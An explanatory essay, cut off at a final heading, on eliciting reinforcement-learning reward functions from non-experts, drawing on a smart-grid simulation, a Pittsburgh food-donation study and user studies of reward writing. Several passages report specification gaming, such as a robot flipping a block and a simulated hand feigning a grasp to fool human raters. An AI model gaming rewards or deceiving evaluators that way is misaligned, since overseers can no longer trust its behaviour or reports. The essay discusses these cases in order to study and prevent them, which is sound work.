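# Eliciting reward functions from people who are not AI experts

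## What a reward function is and who has a stake in it

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Engineers use one in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that produce the highest total over time. Because the system learns only from these numbers and not from examples of correct actions, whoever writes the reward function decides what counts as doing well.

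The people who write a reward function are rarely the ones who know best what should count in it. A tenant knows when the flat gets cold, and a grid operator knows what happens when a whole street charges its batteries at once, but few tenants or grid operators could turn that knowledge into a formula. They are not experts in AI, but they may well be experts in the field where the system will work. Engineers can write the formula but often do not know what belongs in it. Elicitation is a planned procedure for drawing out what a person knows or wants, and it is meant to combine that knowledge with the engineers' ability to write the formula.

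### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a simple example, a household has one battery, which is either full or empty each hour. These are the two *states*. When the battery is full, the household can use the charge for heating, which empties it, or hold it in reserve. When the battery is empty, the household can buy electricity to refill it, or wait. These four choices are the *actions*. Somebody could define a complete reward function by assigning 5 to using the charge, 1 to holding it, −2 to buying electricity (because it costs money) and 0 to waiting.

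A *policy* is the behaviour a system has learned: which action it takes in which state. Comparing policies takes one more ingredient, the *discount factor*, written γ. It is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and it shrinks rewards the later they arrive. A policy that earns r₀ now, r₁ an hour later and r₂ the hour after that has the total

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 counts as 4.5 if it arrives in an hour and as 4.05 if it arrives in two. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when the task never ends.

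Starting from a full battery, the house can use the charge, buy more, use that, and carry on for ever. The rewards then run 5, −2, 5, −2 and so on, and the total comes to (5 − 0.9 × 2) / (1 − 0.9²), or about 16.8. Holding the charge for ever earns 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Using it once and leaving the battery empty earns 5. Here is what happens to those totals when only the reward for buying changes:

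| Policy | Buying = −2 | Buying = −3 | Buying = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, buy, use, buy … | 16.8 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Hold for ever | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Use once, then wait | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Changing the number from −2 to −3 does not affect the best behaviour, which is to drain and refill the house's battery every two hours. At −4, the best behaviour is never to use the battery. The switch happens at about −3.44, an otherwise unremarkable value. A resident who had to supply this reward could be wrong by one unit and get either the right behaviour or the opposite.

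Changing the discount factor γ can also change the best policy. If buying stays at −4 and γ is lowered to 0.5, the best policy becomes the third one, which drains the battery and never refills it (5, against 4 for the cycle and 2 for holding). Choosing γ is therefore partly a judgement about how much the future matters, even though it looks like a technical setting.

A learning system does not start out with such a table. It has to build up estimates from experience, and Rémy Chaput, a computer scientist at Lyon, explains the standard method in his doctoral thesis (Chaput (2022), *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*), in the chapter *Background knowledge and State of the Art*. The method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term worth of action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

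Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is the highest estimate among the actions available there, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, buying has a reward of −2, and all estimates start at zero. The house uses its charge, and the estimate for that action rises to 2.5. It then buys, and the estimate for buying becomes 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 0.125. Buying has an immediate reward of −2, but its estimate is already slightly higher than that for waiting because of the state it leads to. Conversely, as Chaput points out, an action with a high immediate reward is a poor choice if it leads to a state where only low rewards remain.

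With many houses, the definition is longer but works the same way. Chaput's chapter *Learning behaviours* formally defines a reward function that takes the state of the whole environment and the action of one agent, the software that acts for one building, and returns a real number for that agent. The agent's policy gives a probability for each action from the agent's own observations, which cover only part of the state. An agent can therefore gain or lose reward because of facts it cannot observe.

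### What people want, what they say, and what the system receives

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three levels: the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. This scheme starts with what the designer wants. When the task is someone else's wish, there is an extra step, because that person must first put the wish into words for the designer to work from.

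Suppose a resident wants her flat warm on the evenings when her elderly father visits. Asked about heating, she answers "keep the flat comfortable", which leaves out her father's visits. The designer has no measure of comfort, so the designer rewards the system for using close to a target amount of electricity instead. Whatever people supply to determine the reward, whether numbers, weights, comparisons, sentences or arguments, is called the *reward specification*. Hers is *underspecified*, meaning that it allows behaviour other than what she had in mind.

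People can also describe a method instead of a goal. A goal should state what to achieve, not how to achieve it, according to lecture slides that accompany Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. A resident who says "charge the battery at night" may want a low bill, and charging at night stops serving that goal when the tariff changes. According to the same slides, a single number may not be able to express a goal, but it is surprisingly flexible.

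The gap between wish and reward matters because a learning system will exploit it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the block over, which raised that face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through behaviour that the people who set the reward did not want. To rule it out, the researchers would also have had to specify that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are so obvious that nobody would think to mention them.

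Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 such cases by April 2020, blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that the problem gets worse as learners improve. A weak learner may never find the flip, and so ends up closer to what the designer intended, but a strong one finds it. A small error in a reward that was harmless with one system can therefore be ruinous with its successor.

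The difficulty remains when people judge the results instead of writing a formula. In another of their cases, human evaluators watched a simulated hand through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. DeepMind (2022), the Google laboratory where Krakovna and her co-authors worked, also reported that a system can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when it is trained on a correct specification. On this evidence, a good reward function is necessary but does not guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal.

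### Who knows what

A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses the system, designs it, knows its field or is affected by it. In the thesis chapter *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, Chaput argues that AI experts should not choose a system's values on their own, since most of the choices are not purely technical. He proposes a discussion, and his slides *Using argumentation to design reward functions* (Chaput, 2023) list AI experts, domain experts, moral philosophers, legal experts and end users as participants.

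Each group contributes different knowledge, as the electricity example shows. Users know their needs. Only the resident knows about her father's visits, or that she works nights and sleeps through the afternoon. A grid engineer may know nothing of this but can predict consequences, such as the shortage when every battery in the street charges at six o'clock, and can list exceptions, such as a building with medical equipment that must never lose power. Designers know what the sensors measure and what a system can learn from the measurements. If no meter records warmth, the reward can't depend on it, however many residents ask. Regulators know the constraints, including rules on prices and personal data that apply regardless of how much comfort breaking them would bring. Neighbours who never signed up for anything are also affected when the shared supply runs out.

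A designer can't rely on any single group to name everything that matters. The case study *Smart grids and ethics* compares the published literature with interviews at one of the largest electricity distribution operators in the Netherlands. The literature covered health and safety, privacy, security, affordability, equity and sustainability. The interviewees talked mainly about privacy and, to some extent, cybersecurity. A designer who had asked only them would have heard little about affordability or equity.

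Involving all these groups together creates further problems. Chaput notes that AI experts trying to implement "justice" face several definitions from different cultures and have no technical basis for choosing among them, while people without technical training may give a definition too abstract to implement. The participants need a simplified picture of the system that they can all discuss, but a picture that omits the system's errors may lead people to believe it makes none. Reward functions are also usually written as mathematical formulas, which Chaput argues in *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* are hard for regulators, domain experts and lay users to understand. This is plausible, but he presents it as an argument, not as a finding from a study of readers.

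Knowing something is also different from having the right to decide it, which is a matter of participation and legitimacy.

### A neighbourhood that shares electricity

Chaput's thesis contains a simple example that still leaves room for real disagreement. A neighbourhood runs its own small electricity network, a micro-grid, with a local source such as a hydroelectric plant. Every building has solar panels and a battery, and the micro-grid connects to the national grid. The inhabitants are "prosumers", meaning they both produce and consume electricity. An agent makes the hourly decisions for each building.

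An agent has six actions, and can take several at once, each in a chosen quantity:

- consume from the micro-grid
- store energy from the micro-grid in the battery
- consume from the battery
- give energy from the battery to the micro-grid
- buy from the national grid into the battery
- sell from the battery to the national grid

It receives eleven observations. Three concern the building alone: the charge in its battery, its comfort in the previous hour, and its balance of profits and costs from trading. The other eight are shared with everybody: the hour, the energy available in the micro-grid, the energy wasted, the over-consumption that forced the micro-grid to buy from outside, the share of transactions made without the national grid, the median comfort, the proportion of buildings with less than half the median comfort, and a measure of how equally comfort is spread. The design keeps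 the first three private to protect residents from their neighbours' curiosity. It therefore addresses privacy, the main worry of the Dutch interviewees, through the choice of data and not through the reward.

Four values do have a place there. Chaput took them from research on smart grids and gave each a rule:

- **Security of supply:** an action that improves the prosumer's comfort is moral.
- **Affordability:** an action that makes the prosumer pay too much is immoral.
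- **Inclusiveness:** an action that makes comfort more equal between prosumers is moral.
- **Environmental sustainability:** an action that avoids buying from or selling to the national grid is moral.

The research he drew on was aimed at policy-makers, and he rewrote its values from the prosumer's side. Affordability, for instance, originally required the grid's designers to let everyone take part without buying too much. In the simulation, it required the household to stay within its budget.

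The smaller of the two main simulated neighbourhoods has 20 households, 5 offices and 1 school. A household can move up to 2,500 watt-hours in one action, an office 14,100 and the school 205,000, so the school can draw more than all the other buildings together. Each building is one agent with one comfort score, so a school full of children counts as much as a single-family home on the equality measure. Parents and pensioners might well see that choice differently.

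Other parts of the design also turn a wish into a number. The clearest case is sustainability. People presumably want less pollution, but the system is judged on trade with the national grid, and the judgement would be the same if the grid ran entirely on wind. Comfort depends on an hourly "need" for each type of building, which Chaput took from public records of consumption in Anchorage, Alaska, assuming that what a building used is what its inhabitants needed. That assumption fails for a family that left the heating off to save money, and a system trained on that family's record would aim to keep them cold. Neither shortcut is unreasonable in a simulation, but a resident could quickly spot either one if somebody explained the rule to her.

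Reward hacking can occur here too, as a hypothetical example from Chaput illustrates. An agent hoards energy in one hour so that it can give it away in the next and be rewarded for generosity. The gift deserves the reward if each hour is judged separately, but a neighbour who went short during the hoarding would not consider it generous.

Two facts limit what the example can prove. Chaput consulted no users or other stakeholders. He says he took the role of the "almighty" designer, and that a real deployment would require discussing the choices and eliciting the values. The open version of the simulator is deliberately simple, and Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas (2023) state in *Ethical Smart Grid* that agents trained in it could not run a real grid. The simulator can test whether a system learns from a given reward, but only residents can say whether that reward is what they want.

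### The order of the work

Asking them properly means first choosing whom to ask, since an office manager and a tenant on a prepaid meter will describe different neighbourhoods. The next decision is what form the answers should take: weights for the four values, choices between two possible evenings, plain sentences, or arguments for and against an action. The last steps are collecting the answers and combining them, because they will conflict and most learning algorithms accept only one number per step.

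The result then needs to be tested by the behaviour it produces because, as the battery table showed, rewards of −3 and −4 look almost alike on paper. The last step is revision, which can mean returning to any earlier step. If the simulated houses start to hoard, the cause may be a badly chosen number, a question that left out the previous hour, or a failure to consult the one neighbour who would have complained.

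## Deciding who is asked and what their answers settle

Designers have three reasons to ask people about a reward function, and the reason affects whom they should ask and when they can stop. People may know something the designers don't, as a resident who works nights might. People who will live under a rule have a claim to a say in it. And people may accept a rule more readily if they helped to make it. Designers who want only information can stop once they no longer learn anything new. But a tenant who repeats what nineteen others have said still has a claim to a say. If the designers want only acceptance, it may be enough for her to feel that somebody listened.

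Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, sort motives for participation into instrumental ones (participation produces better results) and normative ones (it is right to include the people affected). They warn that "better" can mean closer to what stakeholders need or more profitable for the designers, and that the two may conflict. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) also lists the more ambitious motive of moving decision-making power to people who have less of it.

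People's claim to a say in a decision concerns its *legitimacy*, which is whether those it binds ought to accept it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) similarly call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether people do accept the decision. Tenants might accept a heating rule they had no say in because it came with a free thermostat, or resent a rule chosen by a fair vote.

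Different evidence bears on each reason for involving people. If a reward produces better results after people have contributed to it, that supports the argument from knowledge. If participants say they trust it more, that supports the argument from acceptance. Neither finding can show that people have a right to a say, because that claim needs a moral argument.

Some cases are hard to assign to one reason. Lee and colleagues describe how developers and policymakers in Boston tried to reduce racial disparities with software that scheduled school start times, but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The community objected, and the city never adopted the software. The designers lacked both knowledge of what mattered to the community and its acceptance, and this one case doesn't show whether asking earlier would have saved the project.

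### Fair procedure where values conflict

Suppose the neighbourhood's micro-grid runs short on a January evening. The agents could share the shortage equally, protect the flats with the greatest need, or let households keep the energy they stored in advance. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about which is fair. Lee and colleagues likewise argue that, for algorithms in general, some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once and there is no single correct balance between fairness and efficiency. They cite earlier research on assigning tasks in which some groups wanted random assignment, some wanted everyone's preferences met to a similar degree, and some wanted working time to count as well.

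A grid engineer can predict how each rule would affect the supply, but that expertise gives her no special authority to decide whose flat should be cold. If she decides anyway, she imposes her view on people who may have equally good reasons for another. A fair procedure avoids this if people who disagree about the result can still agree on how to reach one. Such a procedure hears everyone, makes its rules public beforehand, and gives nobody's answer less weight because it is inconvenient. The losers then have a reason to accept the result even though they think it is wrong.

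One objection is that people also disagree about the procedure, since who takes part and how many votes each person gets are themselves questions of value. The argument therefore works only where people agree more about procedures than about outcomes, which is often true but not guaranteed.

A fair procedure can also produce an unjust result, as when nineteen households vote to drain the twentieth's battery every evening. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participants' control to decisions that could be justified by principles everyone shares, though they leave open who should set the limits. In a democracy, legislators have already set some of them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, argue that citizens are rights-holders to whom decision-makers must answer, and that participation organised by a company cannot replace democratic politics. Tenancy law and price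 regulation should then be fixed limits in the reward function, with the residents' discussion taking place within them.

Lee and colleagues think designers can reasonably work alone where everyone already accepts the measure of success. For example, designers don't need to ask people whether a battery should lose less energy while charging.

### Choosing participants for the electricity network

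The first task is to list the people affected. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) object in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that defining stakeholders as everyone a system affects includes people who clearly should not shape the design, such as the owners of for-profit prisons. In the neighbourhood, this definition would include a trader who profits whenever the micro-grid runs short and has to buy expensive evening power.

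A more useful list would record, for each person, what the system can do to them, whether they can leave, and what they know. The trader can take his business elsewhere and knows a lot about prices, so the designers should interview him but not give him a vote. A tenant whose landlord installed the battery can't go elsewhere so easily, and she may not even know that software controls it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), which draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, describes participation as a ladder in which people first need information, then a chance to consent or refuse, and only then can gain the power to shape the outcome. A survey about comfort and cost would ask for this tenant's preferences before she had been told about the system or given a chance to refuse it.

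The simulated neighbourhood has only 20 households, so the designers could ask all of them, but in a town they would need a sample. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 households have prepaid meters, and the designers want a panel of 20. A random draw would include no prepaid households more than one time in three. An open invitation could easily do worse. If 2% of prepaid households and 10% of the others reply, only one of the 96 volunteers will have a prepaid meter, and a panel drawn at random from them will leave out that volunteer about four times in five. Advertising more widely would bring in more volunteers but leave the prepaid share at about 1%.

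Reserving four places for prepaid households solves that problem but creates a smaller one, since 5% of the households now hold 20% of the places. This doesn't matter while the panel is listing concerns. If the designers average the answers, however, they should give each of those four people a weight of 0.25 and each of the other sixteen a weight of about 1.19, unless they mean to give prepaid households extra influence and say so. Delgado and colleagues describe two traditions that differ on this point. Advocates of public deliberation favour random samples that reflect the range of views, while participatory designers often seek out marginalised people.

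Before anyone answers, the designers also need to say what the answers will settle. Suppose the reward will penalise an agent for giving away or selling energy once the battery falls below a reserve, and each of the 20 households names the smallest reserve it could live with. Five say 10% of the battery, ten say 30% and five say 60%. These answers could have three kinds of force:

- **Inform:** the engineers read the answers and set the reserve at 20%, because their simulations show that it reduces purchases from outside.
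- **Constrain:** the engineers have promised a reserve that at least three-quarters of households find sufficient. They can choose any figure from 30% up, and they pick 35%.
- **Decide:** the engineers have promised to use the middle answer, so 30% goes into the reward.

The same 20 answers have produced three different reserves. A designer who sees the answers before deciding how to use them can treat the ones they like as binding and the rest as advice, so the designer has to promise how the answers will be used before collecting them.

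The promise can differ from group to group. One possible plan for the neighbourhood looks like this:

| Group | How to choose them | What their answers do |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | Ask every household | Decide the battery reserve |
| School pupils and staff | Staff and parents elect representatives | Constrain: set a minimum for classroom heating |
| Grid engineers | By expertise | Constrain: rule out rewards that would overload the network |
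| Regulators | By office | Constrain: set legal limits on prices and data |
| Neighbours outside the scheme | Random draw from nearby streets | Inform: report harms the designers missed |
| Power trader | Direct invitation | Inform: explain how prices behave |

Even a binding answer gives people little control if the question is trivial. Delgado and colleagues distinguish four degrees of participation by how much of the process people control. Designers *consult* people by asking them to rank ready-made options, *include* them by letting them discuss those options, and *collaborate* with them by having them help draft the options. In the fourth degree, participants *own* the process, including its rules. If residents voted between two reserves that the company had picked, the result would bind the engineers, but the vote would still be consultation. Residents would have much more control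 if they could also propose that each household keep a manual switch, or that the street do without the agents.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues tested a far-reaching version of this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. Shops and canteens with surplus food call the organisation, a dispatcher chooses a recipient such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose a convenient recipient, so 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The staff wanted software to recommend recipients, but were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so choosing nearby recipients sends food to those who need it less.

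The researchers worked with the organisation's stakeholders for a year. All three staff members who oversaw the matching took part. An email to the organisation's contacts brought in eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). None had a background in programming. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree. Because participants gave interviews as well as their views on the algorithm, the researchers paid them $10 an hour. Fifteen completed every individual session. The clients who would eat the food did not take part. The researchers said that these clients rarely knew how the rescue service worked and that the organisation had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

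Each participant built a model of their own judgement. The researchers had drawn up the relevant factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders: travel time, the recipient's size, the kind of food, the income, poverty and food access of the area it served, and its recent donations. In the first session participants saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each. A learning algorithm then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor, so that a possible match has the score

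β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is the value of one factor and each β is that person's weight for it. The method assumes that a person's sense of a match's worth varies randomly around this score, so close calls can go either way. In the second session participants assigned points to the factors directly, by hand. The researchers then tested both models against the participant's answers to 50 new pairs, and asked which one represented them better without saying which was which.

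Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their handwritten rule. For the 14 people with complete test data, the learned models matched an average of 83% of the new answers and the handwritten rules matched 78%. One man kept his own rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case choices. A staff member stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules but travel time when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of her daily work. The way the researchers asked may have changed what people appeared to value.

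The finished models voted on each donation by ranking all the eligible recipients, and the software added up points according to rank. All but one participant thought votes should depend on a person's role, and their average proposal gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. This mildly supports the argument from fair procedure, since people who weighed the factors differently largely agreed on how to share out the votes. But there were only three staff members, so each held about 15% of the votes, compared with 3% for each person from a recipient organisation. The software then showed the twelve highest-ranked recipients to a dispatcher, who made the final choice, so the participants' answers constrained the decision more than they determined it.

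To test the result, Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers' own:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
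| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. This does not show that participation caused the improvement, because the researchers never compared the algorithm with one that a designer had written alone. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower inequality score of 32, and a competent programmer could probably have fixed much of the skew in an afternoon. The comparison also used past records and only some of the limits that dispatchers faced, so we cannot tell from it whether volunteers would have accepted the drives.

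A smaller finding is better evidence for the argument from knowledge. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One staff member concluded that she had mostly been hearing from the people who complained.

All the participants interviewed said that the organisation's openness and the range of people involved made them trust the algorithm and the organisation more. Eight felt more sympathy for the organisation, some because they had discovered how hard its decisions were. One volunteer came away trusting the organisation less because its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, though she still called the algorithm fair. The interviews covered only people who had volunteered and stayed to the end, and there was no comparison group. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because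 he had come to know and trust the researchers. Acceptance of that kind would be hard to reproduce for a whole city.

The researchers also chose the measures of success and planned to let participants comment on them later. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) instead asked workshop participants what would be the biggest win for lenders and the biggest liability for borrowers, then the reverse, and had them discuss which measures would indicate full fairness, a middling level and failure. It is unclear whether anyone has since measured both outcomes and perceived fairness for a reward that stakeholders built.

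### The case against participation

Most projects that claim to be participatory involve people much less than the food study did. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose authors called their work participatory. Every project asked people about the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, its features, its decision thresholds or its objective, which would include a reward function. None let participants reject AI as a solution. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 projects that set out to learn people's preferences or values, 57 met them only once. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers, one of whom said that by participatory he meant "two hours" and argued that this was better than nothing.

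The critics' best argument is that consulting people can be worse than not asking them at all. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British administrators in 1920s colonial Africa, who governed through local chiefs and used the chiefs' involvement to claim legitimacy. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation by how much power they hand over: "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". An electricity company could hold a workshop, ignore it, and later tell angry tenants that it had consulted them. The tenants would be worse off than if nobody had asked, because their objection would now seem unreasonable. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in urban planning, where some cities require workshops before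 they grant permits and experts can sit through them without taking any advice.

A company can partly answer this charge by publishing a promise beforehand about what people's answers will settle, then reporting what changed. Letting people discuss the reward itself and refuse the system also answers part of it. More workshops or better explanations of the finished system would not help. Even the food study did not let participants decide the largest question, whether to use an algorithm at all, because the organisation had already decided that it wanted one.

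The criticism that samples are unrepresentative is just as serious. According to Birhane and colleagues, the people left out are typically the worst off, who have little literacy, little spare time or the wrong social networks. The food study fits this pattern, because educated volunteers helped decide where food should go but the people who needed it had no model of their own. To include them, designers can reserve places, pay for people's time, and knock on doors instead of sending emails. A larger open invitation does not fix the bias, as the example of the prepaid households showed. Letting someone else speak for the missing group is a weak substitute, but sometimes it is the only one available. For example, a researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues pointed out that children affected by a welfare system have no legal power to decide anything in it.

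Sloane and colleagues argue that people already do unpaid work for machine learning systems without anyone asking them, by labelling images to prove they are human or by correcting a system's mistakes. In the neighbourhood, a family's consumption record trains the agent, and a resident who gets up at midnight to override a bad heating decision is correcting the agent's mistake. Sloane and colleagues propose consent, a way to opt out, and pay. These remedies address the labour itself, but a well-paid participant may still have no power, and someone else may still collect the profits.

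The most instructive case in Birhane and colleagues on who benefits comes from New Zealand, where Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. They refused to share the data with companies and insisted that any technology made from it be built by Māori and benefit them directly. A residents' association could likewise keep control of the street's consumption records and set conditions for the grid operator's use of them.

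All this takes time and money, and it has to be repeated in every new place. Sloane and colleagues argue that consultation has to suit its context and that genuine partnership takes years, whereas technology companies profit by selling the same product everywhere. A company that spent a year agreeing on a reward with the residents of one street would be strongly tempted to install it unchanged in the next hundred streets, whose residents had not agreed to it.

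## Writing goals, rewards and weights by hand

The most direct way to get a reward from people is to have them write it. A resident could state a *goal*, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the battery is full". She could fill in a table of rewards like the one for the household battery. Or she could name what matters to her, such as comfort and cost, and give each a weight. Researchers commonly assume that people without training find goals easier to get right than rewards.

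### Goals against rewards

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested that assumption on 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen wrote specifications, and the other fifteen read specifications and predicted the behaviour.

The writers worked on three small tasks: a robot that moves a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that has to deliver a passenger without running out of charge. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, one of which ended the task. A writer watched a video of a behaviour and then wrote a specification meant to produce it. To specify a goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table with a score for each pairing of a fact and an action, for example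 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers computed the best behaviour under each table and compared it with the video.

These tasks involve no chance, so a behaviour is a single sequence of states and actions. Rani and colleagues call a specification *correct* if the intended sequence is among the best ones under it. A correct specification is *underspecified* if another sequence does equally well. It is *overspecified* if the intended sequence is the only best one, but a goal with fewer facts or a reward with fewer non-zero scores would have achieved the same. A reward table full of zeros is therefore correct but as underspecified as possible, because it makes every sequence equally good.

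Underspecification leads to unexpected behavior, while overspecification works as intended at first but can stop the system from finding a better way. For example, a robot that earns points for walking down the corridor will keep doing so after somebody unlocks a shorter route.

| Study | Answers of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 (15 people, 3 tasks) | 18% | 47% |
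| Videos also marked facts that became false | 15 (5 people, 3 tasks) | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions | 15 (15 people, 1 task) | 67% | 67% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because people listed facts that were true for a while but not at the end. For example, they would include "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot in the video had put it down before finishing, so their goal described an end state that could never occur. This mistake does less harm in a reward table, which can give points for picking the suitcase up and more points for finishing. The gap closed when new videos pointed out which facts had stopped being true, although with five participants the difference between 73% and 67% is a single answer.

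The scoring also favoured rewards somewhat. A goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong, but a reward that allowed other behaviour besides the intended one counted as correct. Four of the 21 correct rewards did this. Counting these as wrong lowers the share of correct rewards from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share for goals.

The study doesn't support the idea that ordinary people can state goals but not rewards. Participants in the main study did poorly at both, getting 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong, and almost all the correct answers were overspecified.

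Writing rewards took people about 1.8 times as long as writing goals, and they rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the fifteen writers said that goals were easier, and eleven found them more intuitive. But they got most of those goals wrong, so a designer shouldn't choose between the two forms by asking people which one they like.

Participants did much better at prediction. The second group saw a correct specification and picked which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. Reading a tidy specification that somebody else wrote and choosing from three answers is easier than predicting what one's own messy table will do. Still, the gap suggests that people who cannot write a reward may be able to spot a bad one if they see the resulting behaviour.

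Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that the tasks were small enough for participants to go through every fact. Participants also had a video of the behaviour to copy, but a resident has no video of how she wants her heating to run over the winter. The agents in these tasks could not get stuck in loops, whereas a heating system runs in a loop by design, and people with training make mistakes when rewards repeat.

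### What trained practitioners get wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people from four American research universities an hour to train the best agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had either worked with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The agent is on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is for it to be hungry on as few steps as possible.

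A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one participant wrote something more elaborate. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners only 14 did, so 53% of these trained people had written a reward that failed to describe a very simple task. (That 47% succeeded, just as in the suitcase study, is a coincidence. The tasks are too different to compare.)

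The researchers had asked participants to think aloud, and the comments show where the rewards went wrong. Twenty-five participants ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which is best, and −1 to being both, which is worst. Hungry but not thirsty seemed better than thirsty but not hungry, so these got 0.3 and −0.35. The ranking is sensible, but the best behaviour under these rewards is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.3 on almost every step. If it sets out for food nine steps away, it has only about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and once thirsty it loses 1 point a step all the way back.

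A learning algorithm adds rewards up, so how long a condition lasts matters as much as how good it is. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them called it a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet the reward function that Booth and colleagues report for the same person gives that condition 0.5 and fails when the corners are far apart. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a smaller example. If a robot gets 1 for each step towards its goal and 0 for other steps, it can get more by walking back and forth than by arriving. Giving it -1 for every step until it arrives removes the problem, because the total is then minus the time taken.

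Booth and colleagues found another fault, which they call overfitting. A reward is overfit if it works well with the learning algorithm its designer tested it with, but another reward does better across the range of algorithms people might use. They trained a simple learner ten times on each of 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task, ranked the rewards by how long the agent went without hunger, then changed one setting and ranked them again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

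The participants also overfit their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose test for overfitting, because a better result from any earlier reward with any of the three algorithms counts. But some of the differences were very large. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

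People usually write rewards by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had done so for their latest reward. This carries an extra risk when the reward belongs to someone else. An engineer who adjusts the residents' numbers to make the software learn faster changes what the residents agreed to, and may have to do it again when the company replaces the software. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn it. The residents would decide on the first version, and the engineers could adjust the second as long as they judged the results by the first.

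### From objectives to weights

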